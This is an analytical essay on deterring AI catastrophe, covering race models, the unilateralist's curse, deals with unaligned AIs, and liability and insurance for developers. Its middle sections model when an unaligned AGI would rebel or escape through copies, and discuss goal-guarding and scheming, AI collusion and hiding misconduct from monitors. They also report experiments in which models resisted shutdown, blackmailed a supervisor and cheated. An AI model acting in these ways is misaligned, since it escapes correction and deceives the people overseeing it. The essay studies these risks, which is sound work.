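For a laboratory that sincerely fears the risk, assurance that its rivals will hold back may matter more than the threat of punishment. Suppose it values success at 100 and a disaster at −900, and puts the risk of disaster at 15%. If everybody else held back, building would be worth 85 minus 135, or −50, so it would rather wait. It builds only because it expects somebody else to build if it doesn't. In July 2026, according to CBS News, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.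 Signing a letter takes little effort, but it is what one would expect from people who want to slow down and don't want to do it alone.

Governments may accept even more risk than companies. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race might similarly tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Suppose an official values victory at 100 and both defeat and disaster at zero. If he is sure that his country will lose unless it builds AGI, he will accept even a 90% risk of disaster, because a 10% chance of victory is better than none.

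Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the scientists went ahead with the test. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. However, Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, so the Americans were no longer afraid of losing that race.

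### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability level between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

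A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. At an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster, like the official who would accept a 90% risk. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would actually prefer the disaster.)

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, and for the same values of µ and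 enmity they give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous as more teams join and as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If abilities are public, the leader lowers its safety level until the second-place team would no longer gain by choosing an even lower one. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster.

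Extra teams can make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ at 10, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge if enmity and µ are both low. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Halving it in the table's example cuts the risk for five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%.

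Nobody can measure µ for a real AI race, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model is useful here because every team in it knows exactly how much risk its precautions leave. No team wants a disaster, but they still skimp on safety because taking more precautions would lose them the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include punishment, but it is easy to add. If a team that causes a disaster is certain to suffer a penalty S, the safety level in the case without information becomes

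(S + µ(1 + S)/n) / (e + S)

again with a maximum of 1. For the five teams, a penalty equal to the value of success raises safety from 0.4 to 0.9, so the risk falls from 60% to 10%. A penalty one and a half times the value of success eliminates it. So outcome-based threats could work very well on racing developers, provided that they know the risk and that a government survives to punish them. If the disaster kills everybody, S drops out of the formula and the risk is 60% again.

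### The most optimistic project

Even if there were no race and every laboratory cared only about the common good, one laboratory that was too optimistic about a harmful project could still go ahead with it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement.

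Suppose releasing a certain AI system would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each laboratory estimates this value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. A laboratory wrongly releases the system if its error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. With N laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50% for four laboratories and 82% for ten.

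The outcome depends on the highest estimate, which among ten laboratories will typically be about +0.5, even though the average of the ten will probably be close to the truth. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting, but rabbits became the country's most reviled pest. The threat of a ruinous legal penalty for causing a rabbit plague would hardly have worried him, because he didn't expect to cause one.

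The same selection weakens outcome-based threats against AI developers. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a system with a 10% risk of disaster. Nine estimate the risk correctly, and the tenth thinks it is 0.1%. Success is worth 100 to each, so without a threat all ten go ahead. If a disaster is certain to bring a penalty of 1,000, each of the nine expects to gain 90 and lose 100, so it holds back. The tenth expects to lose only 1 from the penalty, so it goes ahead. The threat does a lot of good, because one laboratory now risks a disaster instead of ten, but that laboratory is the one least likely to see any point in precautions. If the disaster would kill everybody, the penalty doesn't hold back the other nine either, because nobody would be left to impose it.

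The 82% figure is probably too high for real laboratories, because it assumes their errors are independent. Laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If they all made exactly the same error, ten laboratories would be no more dangerous than one, and the figure would fall to 16%.

Another objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, takes up a point that Bostrom and colleagues concede, that a lot of progress came from mavericks who ignored everyone else's disapproval. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have compensated for too much deference in the past. The objection seems even weaker for an unaligned AGI, because the historical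 record can't include a maverick who killed everybody and so may make unilateral action look safer than it is.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each laboratory correct for the curse by asking what it would think if it turned out to be the most optimistic of the group. On their assumptions, a laboratory in a group of four should act only if its estimate is above 1, not merely above zero. The group could also vote, or share its evidence before anyone decides. Sharing evidence seems to conflict with the race model, in which teams are safest if they know nothing about each other, but the two results concern different kinds of information. Hearing why others think a system is dangerous helps a laboratory, while hearing how close they are to building one can make the race worse, but a single test result may reveal both.

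## Whether an unaligned AGI can itself be deterred

Even if an unaligned AGI was created by accident, its later actions are deliberate. If it is about as capable as a person, it can make plans, compare their likely results and take a threat into account. A developer who never expected a catastrophe had no reason to consider the penalty for causing one, but the AGI might have a reason to consider penalties if it has something to lose and expects to keep it by behaving.

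### Nothing to hold hostage

Unlike a government, an unaligned AGI may have no territory, population or industry for an enemy to threaten. Threatening to switch it off works only if it foresees the shutdown and cares about continuing to run. An agent started up for one small job may not care. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't seem to have expected any punishment. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study of misconduct by AI agents, found nothing in the record that matched classical deterrence.

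Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, also doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control. They work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They argue that economic sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs may lose their effect once such a system can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy. They also criticise developers for training AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an adversary the war plans.

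The argument that retaliation could not coerce an unaligned AGI goes too far. The system described in that argument wants to preserve itself and needs electricity, so it has something to lose. The argument's stronger point is that people may be unable to destroy the system or cut off its power.

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) considers AI systems that earn or steal enough money to pay for their own computing. He thinks they would be far harder to shut down than a system on a laboratory's known cluster. They might also be hard to identify. In a crisis between two nuclear powers, one government could detect such a system and believe that its rival controlled it. Retaliation would then fall on the rival instead of the system.

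An AGI that can copy itself is harder to deter. Suppose a system has copies in 20 data centres, and the authorities have an independent 90% chance of destroying each copy. Their chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the system only wants some copy to survive and pursue its goals, a threat to destroy any one copy will hardly deter it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, suggests that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker.

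However, making copies of itself gives an AGI little protection while the developer controls every computer the copies run on, because the developer could threaten to shut them all down if one misbehaved. Copies weaken this threat mainly after some have escaped, so the threat might still discourage an AGI from trying to escape.

### When rebellion pays

A system that is still fairly weak may have a good reason to obey. Suppose it values winning control of the world at 100 and cooperating with people at 10, and that a failed rebellion would cost it 20. If p is its chance of winning, it rebels when

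p × 100 − (1 − p) × 20 > 10

This simplifies to 120p > 30, where p is the AGI's chance of success, so the AGI rebels once p passes 25%. Below that, it does better by cooperating, even though its goals conflict with what people want.

People can raise this threshold by making failure worse or cooperation better. If a failed rebellion costs 60 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 44%. If the cost stays at 20 and cooperation is worth 50 instead of 10, it rises to 58%. Each change is 40 units, but the reward has more effect because the system always loses it by rebelling and suffers the penalty only if the rebellion fails. To reach 58% by threats alone, people would have to raise the cost of failure to 116.

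Deterring an unaligned AGI requires it to believe that people will leave it alone if it cooperates. Salib and Goldstein argue that this belief would usually be wrong. An AI company owns its systems and has strong reasons to delete or retrain one with the wrong goals, just as software companies retire buggy programs. Criminal penalties therefore add no deterrence, because the system already expects to be deleted or retrained even if it cooperates.

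Suppose the AGI thinks there is a 60% chance that its operators will delete it even if it behaves, and suppose deletion is as bad for it as a failed rebellion, at −20. Cooperation is then worth −8 on average, and the threshold falls from 25% to 10%. If the AGI is certain that they will delete it, the threshold is zero, and a harsher form of deletion would not raise it.

The threshold also shows which systems are worth trying to deter. Salib and Goldstein sort systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system whatever it wants, and a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. Threats and offers matter most for moderate-power systems, which could win or lose a conflict with humanity. Salib and Goldstein expect this middle range to be wide. If it is narrow, a system may pass through it before anyone has time to threaten it.

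### Why obedience may not last

As a system becomes more capable, its chance of winning rises while the threat stays the same. To restrain a system with a 95% chance of winning, people would have to make a failed rebellion more than 17 times as bad for it as winning would be good, or make cooperation worth more than 94% of what it would gain by winning.

Good behaviour can also hide bad goals. If a system would turn against people only when its chance of winning was above 25%, it will do as they ask while that chance is 5%, just as a system that shares their goals would. Its operators might watch it behave well for two years and then give it more computers, more money and less supervision, which could raise its chance above 25%.

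A system might behave well to protect its goals even before deployment. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this "goal-guarding". An AI that wants to gain power in the future performs well in training so that training doesn't replace its goals and a system with those goals can eventually escape. Such systems might also help each other. *Scheming AIs* recounts a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI that wants paperclips reads the code of an AI that wants staples and finds a commitment to share the proceeds of a takeover. Such cooperation would weaken Tyre's hope that AI agents might keep order by punishing any member that broke the rules, since they could agree to break them together.

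However, waiting is also risky for the system. Its developer will probably replace it with a newer model before it becomes strong enough to win, and the newer model may have different goals. This risk gives people leverage to bargain with the system.

### Offering something better than rebellion

Salib and Goldstein model people and an unaligned AGI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack.

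They first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In their example, people still make the system work for them but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give the system more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

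The system would also have reason to doubt the promise. Keeping it would cost people money, and a later government could repeal the right. If people expected the system to grow stronger, they would be tempted to attack while they could still win, and the system could work this out.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. People might, for example, give an AGI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. A court can enforce a small sale, but it could not enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue. Trade also creates value, whereas a right not to be deleted mostly transfers value from people to the system. Suppose trade adds 300 a year to what each side gets from peace. Within seven years, peace is worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, if both sides value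 later gains as much as immediate ones.

However, trade also makes the system richer, and it could honour every contract for years and then attack once it no longer needed the courts. Salib and Goldstein reply that it may need people for longer than many expect. Even if it were better than people at every task, it could gain by hiring them for the tasks where its advantage was smallest and spending its own time on the rest.

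A more limited proposal is to bargain with an unaligned system while it is too weak to win. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a system with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The system expects a more capable successor, which may not share its goals and will have no obligation to reward its help. People could offer to donate to a foundation that represents the system's interests, and in return it might reveal that it is unaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws that a later system could exploit. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the system had done what it promised.

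The same offer may fail with the successor. A system that wants as much as possible and has a good chance of taking over would need a very large payment, perhaps a large share of the future. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore suggests trying to make AIs risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a small certain payment to a gamble on controlling everything. In the earlier example, this could make cooperation worth 50 to the system without people giving up half the world. Small payments would also add little to the system's power, and people could build a record of making them.

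The system would still have to believe that people would pay it. *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have a lot of control over what an AI remembers and perceives. They could invent a foundation, a bank statement and a long record of honest payments. Redwood Research notes that developers sometimes try to teach AIs false facts, which makes an honest offer harder to recognise. An AI also takes a risk by negotiating, because people may learn that it is unaligned and then pay it nothing, and it may not remember the conversation.

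People, for their part, may not know whether an AI has kept its side of a deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes between things an AI could offer that people can check at once and things they can verify only later. Researchers can check an AI's account of how it sabotaged an experiment, but if it promises never to attempt a takeover, they may learn that it was lying only when it makes the attempt. The paper therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon. It also warns that the people negotiating may have nothing suitable to offer. Redwood Research, for example, can't promise an AI a share of humanity's distant future.

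There may also be little time to make a deal. If capabilities jump quickly, a system could go from being so weak that its developer can control it without offering anything in return to being so strong that nothing the developer could reasonably offer would satisfy it.

The AI publication Transformer raises a more basic difficulty in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* A deal, like a threat, requires somebody who wants something and somebody else who knows what it is. The taxonomy requires only that an AI behave better because of the offer and respond to whether people keep their side of it. The AI needn't be conscious, or even pursue the same goals from one conversation to the next. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that developers should explain the situation to increasingly capable AIs and offer them alternatives to working for people. This might at least help people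 find out what the AIs want.

### Penalties in training

Developers penalise AI systems constantly during training, but this is mostly different from threatening them. When a model does something its trainers dislike, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make it less likely to do that again. This changes the model's inclinations, even if the model doesn't foresee the penalty or mind it. A threat leaves those inclinations in place and tries to give the model a reason not to act on them.

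*How to Count AIs* (2026) roughly distinguishes the responses to incentives that training builds into a system's weights from its responses to outside incentives once it is running, such as fines or the loss of its assets. The system may respond to these outside incentives if they affect its goals and it learns about them.

Training can therefore work on a system that has nothing to lose, but if trainers penalise only the misconduct they notice, they may teach the model to hide it. *Deviant Machines* compares this to "restrictive deterrence", in which criminals respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of whether they do. It cites a finding by Anthropic that grading pressure on a model's written reasoning "substantially damaged" people's ability to monitor one line of models. As a precaution, trainers could keep the signals they penalise separate from the signals that monitors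 read, for instance by penalising what a model does but not its written reasoning.

A goal-guarding system blurs the distinction between deterring a system and changing its goals, because it treats the prospect of retraining as a threat. It behaves well to avoid having its goals changed, so its trainers may think they have changed those goals more than they have.

Training can also give a system something to lose. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on single questions and answers to value their continued operation. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another AI talked to the model for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the model's self-preservation from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own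 survival, though it neither refused an order nor deceived anyone. A model like this is easier to threaten with shutdown, but it also has a stronger motive to resist.

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. Such an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown, but the threat of shutdown would not deter it, because shutdown would be its goal. It might even misbehave in order to be shut down.

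### Agents that refuse to give in

Even an AGI that had a lot to lose might ignore threats on principle. Suppose its operators threaten to erase an archive that it values unless it reveals a secret. The secret is worth 30 to them, and erasing the archive would cost them 5, since they use it as well. If y is the chance that the system gives in, the threat is worth making when

y × 30 − (1 − y) × 5 > 0

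or when y is above about 14%. If the operators know that the system gives in less often than that, they won't bother to threaten it.

Once people have threatened an unaligned AGI, it may do better by giving in. But if it chooses a general policy instead of deciding each case separately, it may do better by always refusing, because people who can predict the refusal won't threaten it. Some decision theorists think that highly capable agents would reason this way. People do something similar when they refuse to pay ransoms so that kidnappers have no reason to take hostages.

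The argument depends on the operators predicting the policy. If they can't, they may make the threat anyway, and the system loses the archive by following its policy. Both sides also lose if the operators commit in advance to carrying out their threats and the system commits in advance to ignoring them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that commitments in general help agents trust each other, but can also enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave no way to back out.

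However, the argument applies to fewer threats than it first appears to. The operators would erase the archive only to get their way, so a system that never gives in removes their reason to make the threat. But if a system were attacking people, they would shut it down to protect themselves, even if they knew that the prospect of shutdown would never deter any system. Refusing to give in doesn't make that shutdown less likely, so a system that follows this policy still has reason to avoid provoking it. The threats it would ignore are mostly extra punishments whose only purpose is deterrence.

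### How current models respond

Several published experiments have tested how existing models respond to the prospect of detection or shutdown, though none can test a threat on an unaligned AGI. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

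*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* builds on that work. Researchers told three models the chance of an audit, which they varied from 0 to 95%. As the stated chance rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, and the models' reasoning mentioned the audit more often. This resembles the research on crime that Tyler reviewed, in which the perceived certainty of punishment mattered most.

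The researchers also told the models that misconduct would lead to layoffs among the engineers or the deactivation of other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their behaviour didn't change consistently. This is some evidence against holding a system's copies hostage, though a system with long-term plans for its copies might care more about them. None of the three models could have won anything like control of the world, so while the experiment shows that fear of detection can affect a model with little to gain, it doesn't show that this fear would restrain one with a good chance of winning.

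It is also unclear whether the models treated the audit as a threat or as a hint about what the researchers wanted. In another part of the experiment, the researchers told the models that the scenario was a test. Opus 4 barely changed its behaviour and R1 improved somewhat, but Sonnet 4 improved as much as it had when the chance of an audit was high. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a related problem in tests of cheating by AI models. When researchers asked a model the same question twice, it treated the repetition as a request for a different answer.

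What models say about deterrence is also a poor guide to how it affects their behavior. In that study, the DeepSeek and Qwen models cited deterrence most often when they refused to cheat in hypothetical cases, but a cue in their instructions meant to reduce actual cheating had no effect on them. The same cue cut cheating by another model, Kimi K3, from 95% to 43%. The study suggests building supervision into an agent's surroundings instead of only mentioning it in the instructions.

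*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found similar differences between models. The researchers varied the wording of a rule and what they told the models about its enforcement. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another, and scores on standard benchmarks didn't predict which models would comply. Some models mostly treated rules as binding, while others weighed them against costs, deadlines and the user's wishes, much as deterrence theory assumes. Naming a penalty could backfire, because a system that would have obeyed a plain prohibition might instead treat the rule as optional and calculate that breaking it was worth the penalty. The economists Gneezy and Rustichini had described this effect in 2000.

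Evidence that models want to survive is mixed. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two agents were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when researchers described the situation as a game. None of the other five models attacked in either version. The percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials.

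A model that argues against its own replacement may have a self-preservation bias, or it may rate the replacement as worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design that could separate these explanations. Researchers ask a model whether a company should replace an AI system, sometimes casting the model as that system and sometimes as a neutral adviser. If the model defends the old system only when cast in that role, its assessment of the software is probably not the reason.

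In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2%.

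Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown to carry out a catastrophe. The models had a task to finish, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. He also cites follow-up work by Google DeepMind, in which the resistance disappeared when researchers explained to three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is reassuring about shutdown but less so about deterrence, because the threat of replacement is unlikely to deter a model that doesn't resist being replaced.

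## Punishing careless development before a disaster

Developers are easier to threaten than AI systems. They have money and careers to lose, they usually know whether they have run their tests, and the authorities know where to find them. A government can therefore punish developers within its jurisdiction for skipping the tests, without waiting to see whether their systems cause a catastrophe.

In the earlier example, extra care cost the overconfident developer 5, and he refused to pay for it even when a disaster was certain to bring a penalty of 1,000. Suppose he now expects a 30% chance that inspectors will catch him if he skips the tests, and a fine of 20 if they do. Skipping the tests has an expected cost of 6, which is more than the 5 he saves, so he runs them even if he thinks a disaster is impossible.

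Ignoring whatever else he thinks the care is worth, he takes it if

r × F > C

where r is the chance that inspectors catch him skipping it, F is the fine and C is the cost of the care. His estimate of the risk of disaster has dropped out, and that was what he had got wrong. With a fine of 20, inspectors need to catch more than 25% of the developers who skip the tests.

Inspectors also have to avoid fining careful developers. If sloppy inspectors fined 10% of the developers who had run every test, running the tests would lower the developer's risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth 4 to him, so he would skip the tests.

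### How often to inspect and how much to fine

A government could get the same expected fine of 6 by catching 1% of offenders and fining them 600. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gives the classic analysis of this choice. In Becker's model a person commits an offence if he expects to be better off than he would be by spending his time on something else. Raising either the probability of conviction, p, or the punishment, f, therefore reduces the number of offences, O. The government tries to minimise society's total loss:

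L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

D is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains. C is now the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the loss to society from punishment. In that term, b is about zero for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and more than one for prison, which harms the prisoner and costs the public money.

Inspectors are expensive and fines cost almost nothing to impose, so if offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. If offenders like taking risks, however, a higher chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment. Becker thought the evidence on serious crime in the United States fitted this pattern. Very harsh penalties may also make judges and juries unwilling to convict.

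A large fine deters a company less if the company can't pay it in full. If the company has only 100, a fine of 600 is no worse for it than a fine of 100. A 1% chance of losing everything then has an expected cost of 1, while the tests cost 5, so the company skips them. Inspectors would have to catch more than 5% of offenders to make testing worthwhile for the company, however large the fine.

### Companies that cannot pay

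Economists call someone judgment-proof if he cannot pay for all the harm he causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly as he would one that makes him liable for $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, even if nobody should build it. The utility might also spend too little on running the plant safely.

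The liability rule affects how bad the second problem is. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Suppose extra care would cost a company 5 and cut its risk of an accident from 10% to 5%, and an accident would do far more harm than the company could pay for. Under strict liability, care reduces the company's chance of losing everything by 5 percentage points, so it takes care only if it has more than 100. Under negligence, care removes the whole 10% chance of losing everything, so the company takes care if it has more than 50. A company with 75 would therefore take care under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

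Negligence liability depends partly on a company's conduct, but a court examines that conduct only after somebody has been harmed. Human extinction is the extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, because the expected penalty for it is zero under either negligence or strict liability.

Companies can become judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe, in disasters much smaller than an existential catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether leading AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, an amount it says insurers could feasibly cover, or mostly cover. It considers existential risks obviously uninsurable, at least commercially. Some disasters between these two levels would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance but leave the courts open.

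One remedy Shavell discusses is compulsory insurance, which could help with overconfident developers as well as those too poor to pay damages. Suppose an insurer must cover damages of 100, and thinks the chance of having to pay is 10% without the tests and 1% with them. Ignoring its other costs, it charges 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. These premiums depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the developer's. Even if he thinks both are absurd, he gains by running the tests, because they cost him 5 and lower his premium by 9.

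Compulsory insurance gives a developer a reason to run safety tests only if the insurer can tell whether he ran them. If it can't, the insurer charges the same premium either way and the developer skips the tests. In Shavell's model, people with full compulsory insurance take no care at all when the insurer can't observe it, whereas without insurance they would take some care to protect their own assets. Shavell suggests that an insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device but may not know how well the company trains its operators.

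*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for leading AI developers, modelled on nuclear power's. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout hopes that insurers would monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. Insurers might also restrain the most optimistic laboratory, although it could look for the most optimistic insurer. And an insurer whose policy pays out at most $20 billion has no more financial reason to fear a $1 trillion disaster than a $20 billion one.

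Imprisonment may deter people who have no money to lose. Shavell lists it among the remedies but notes that it is costly to society.

### Liability or inspection

Direct regulation avoids the problem by checking on people before they cause harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares regulation with liability on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

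One argument for liability is that AI developers know their own systems better than officials do, so they may find cheaper and better precautions than regulations would require. This argument is weaker if the developers are overconfident. A strong argument for regulation is that developers might be unable to pay for the damage they cause, and this argument gets stronger as the possible disaster gets larger.

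*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) compares the costs of enforcement using restaurants as an example. A $2,000 sprinkler system lowers the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, which prevents an expected $3,000 of harm. Verifying that a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. A regulator has to inspect every restaurant, but a court has to verify only after a fire, which happens to 1% of restaurants with sprinklers, so its average cost is $5 per restaurant. The threat of a lawsuit gets the sprinklers installed just as well as inspections do, as long as the restaurants can pay for the harm.

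Saving on inspections would hardly matter for AI. Few laboratories can train the most capable models, and inspecting each one thoroughly would cost very little compared with a catastrophe. But if more and more groups become able to build AGI, as the proliferation argument claims, inspectors will eventually have many developers to check, as they do with restaurants, and many of those developers will be hidden.

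Governments can use both liability and safety regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither is always better than the other and that using both is generally better than using one alone. Regulators lack perfect information, while liability is too weak when people may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for the harm they cause.

### Punitive damages for near misses

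Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to make liability cover disasters that nobody could pay for. When an AI system does a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, courts could punish the developer for the catastrophe that might have happened. Weil (2024) makes this proposal in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a reply to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which discusses what courts could do before and after regulators step in. Weil reads the earlier paper as treating lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

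In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages (damages beyond compensation for harm), so each gets another $20 million.

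A developer who expected such a judgment would have reason to reduce the larger risk, even though no court could collect $1 trillion from him. He would also have reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of. Weil considers this an advantage over detailed rules, because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

American law is a serious obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. In Weil's example, the punitive damages would also be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the recklessness requirement, but he considers legislation the more likely route.

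*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that smaller harms correlated with the uninsurable risks may be difficult to find, and that punitive damages would give developers only an indirect and noisy signal about those risks. The signal would certainly be noisy if juries had to estimate tiny probabilities. A jury that put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would award $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil answers that every policy for reducing the risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed.

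A harder problem is that a system may not cause a smaller harm before the disaster. Suppose only one in ten of the systems that carry this risk does something like the clinical trial first. The average developer of such a system then expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the harm he should take into account. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion, about what insurers could cover. If only one in a hundred did, the court would have to award $200 billion, and the developer would probably be judgment-proof again.

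Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if such warning shots are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. An unaligned AGI that behaves well until it can win would produce few of them. Developers could also make them rarer without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a system not to commit minor frauds without changing its larger aims. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer paper, Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to do this. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. But a court applying that test would have to know which precautions work against a catastrophe that has never happened.

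The proposal is also still an outcome-based threat, though the outcome is less severe. A developer who is sure that his system is aligned doesn't expect it to defraud patients any more than he expects it to kill everyone. To address this, Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer who could neither buy a policy nor persuade investors to put up enough capital would not be allowed to deploy the system. Weil admits that this requirement is partly regulation, but it is also the part of his plan most likely to influence a developer who doesn't believe in the risk.

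### Evidence from drink-driving

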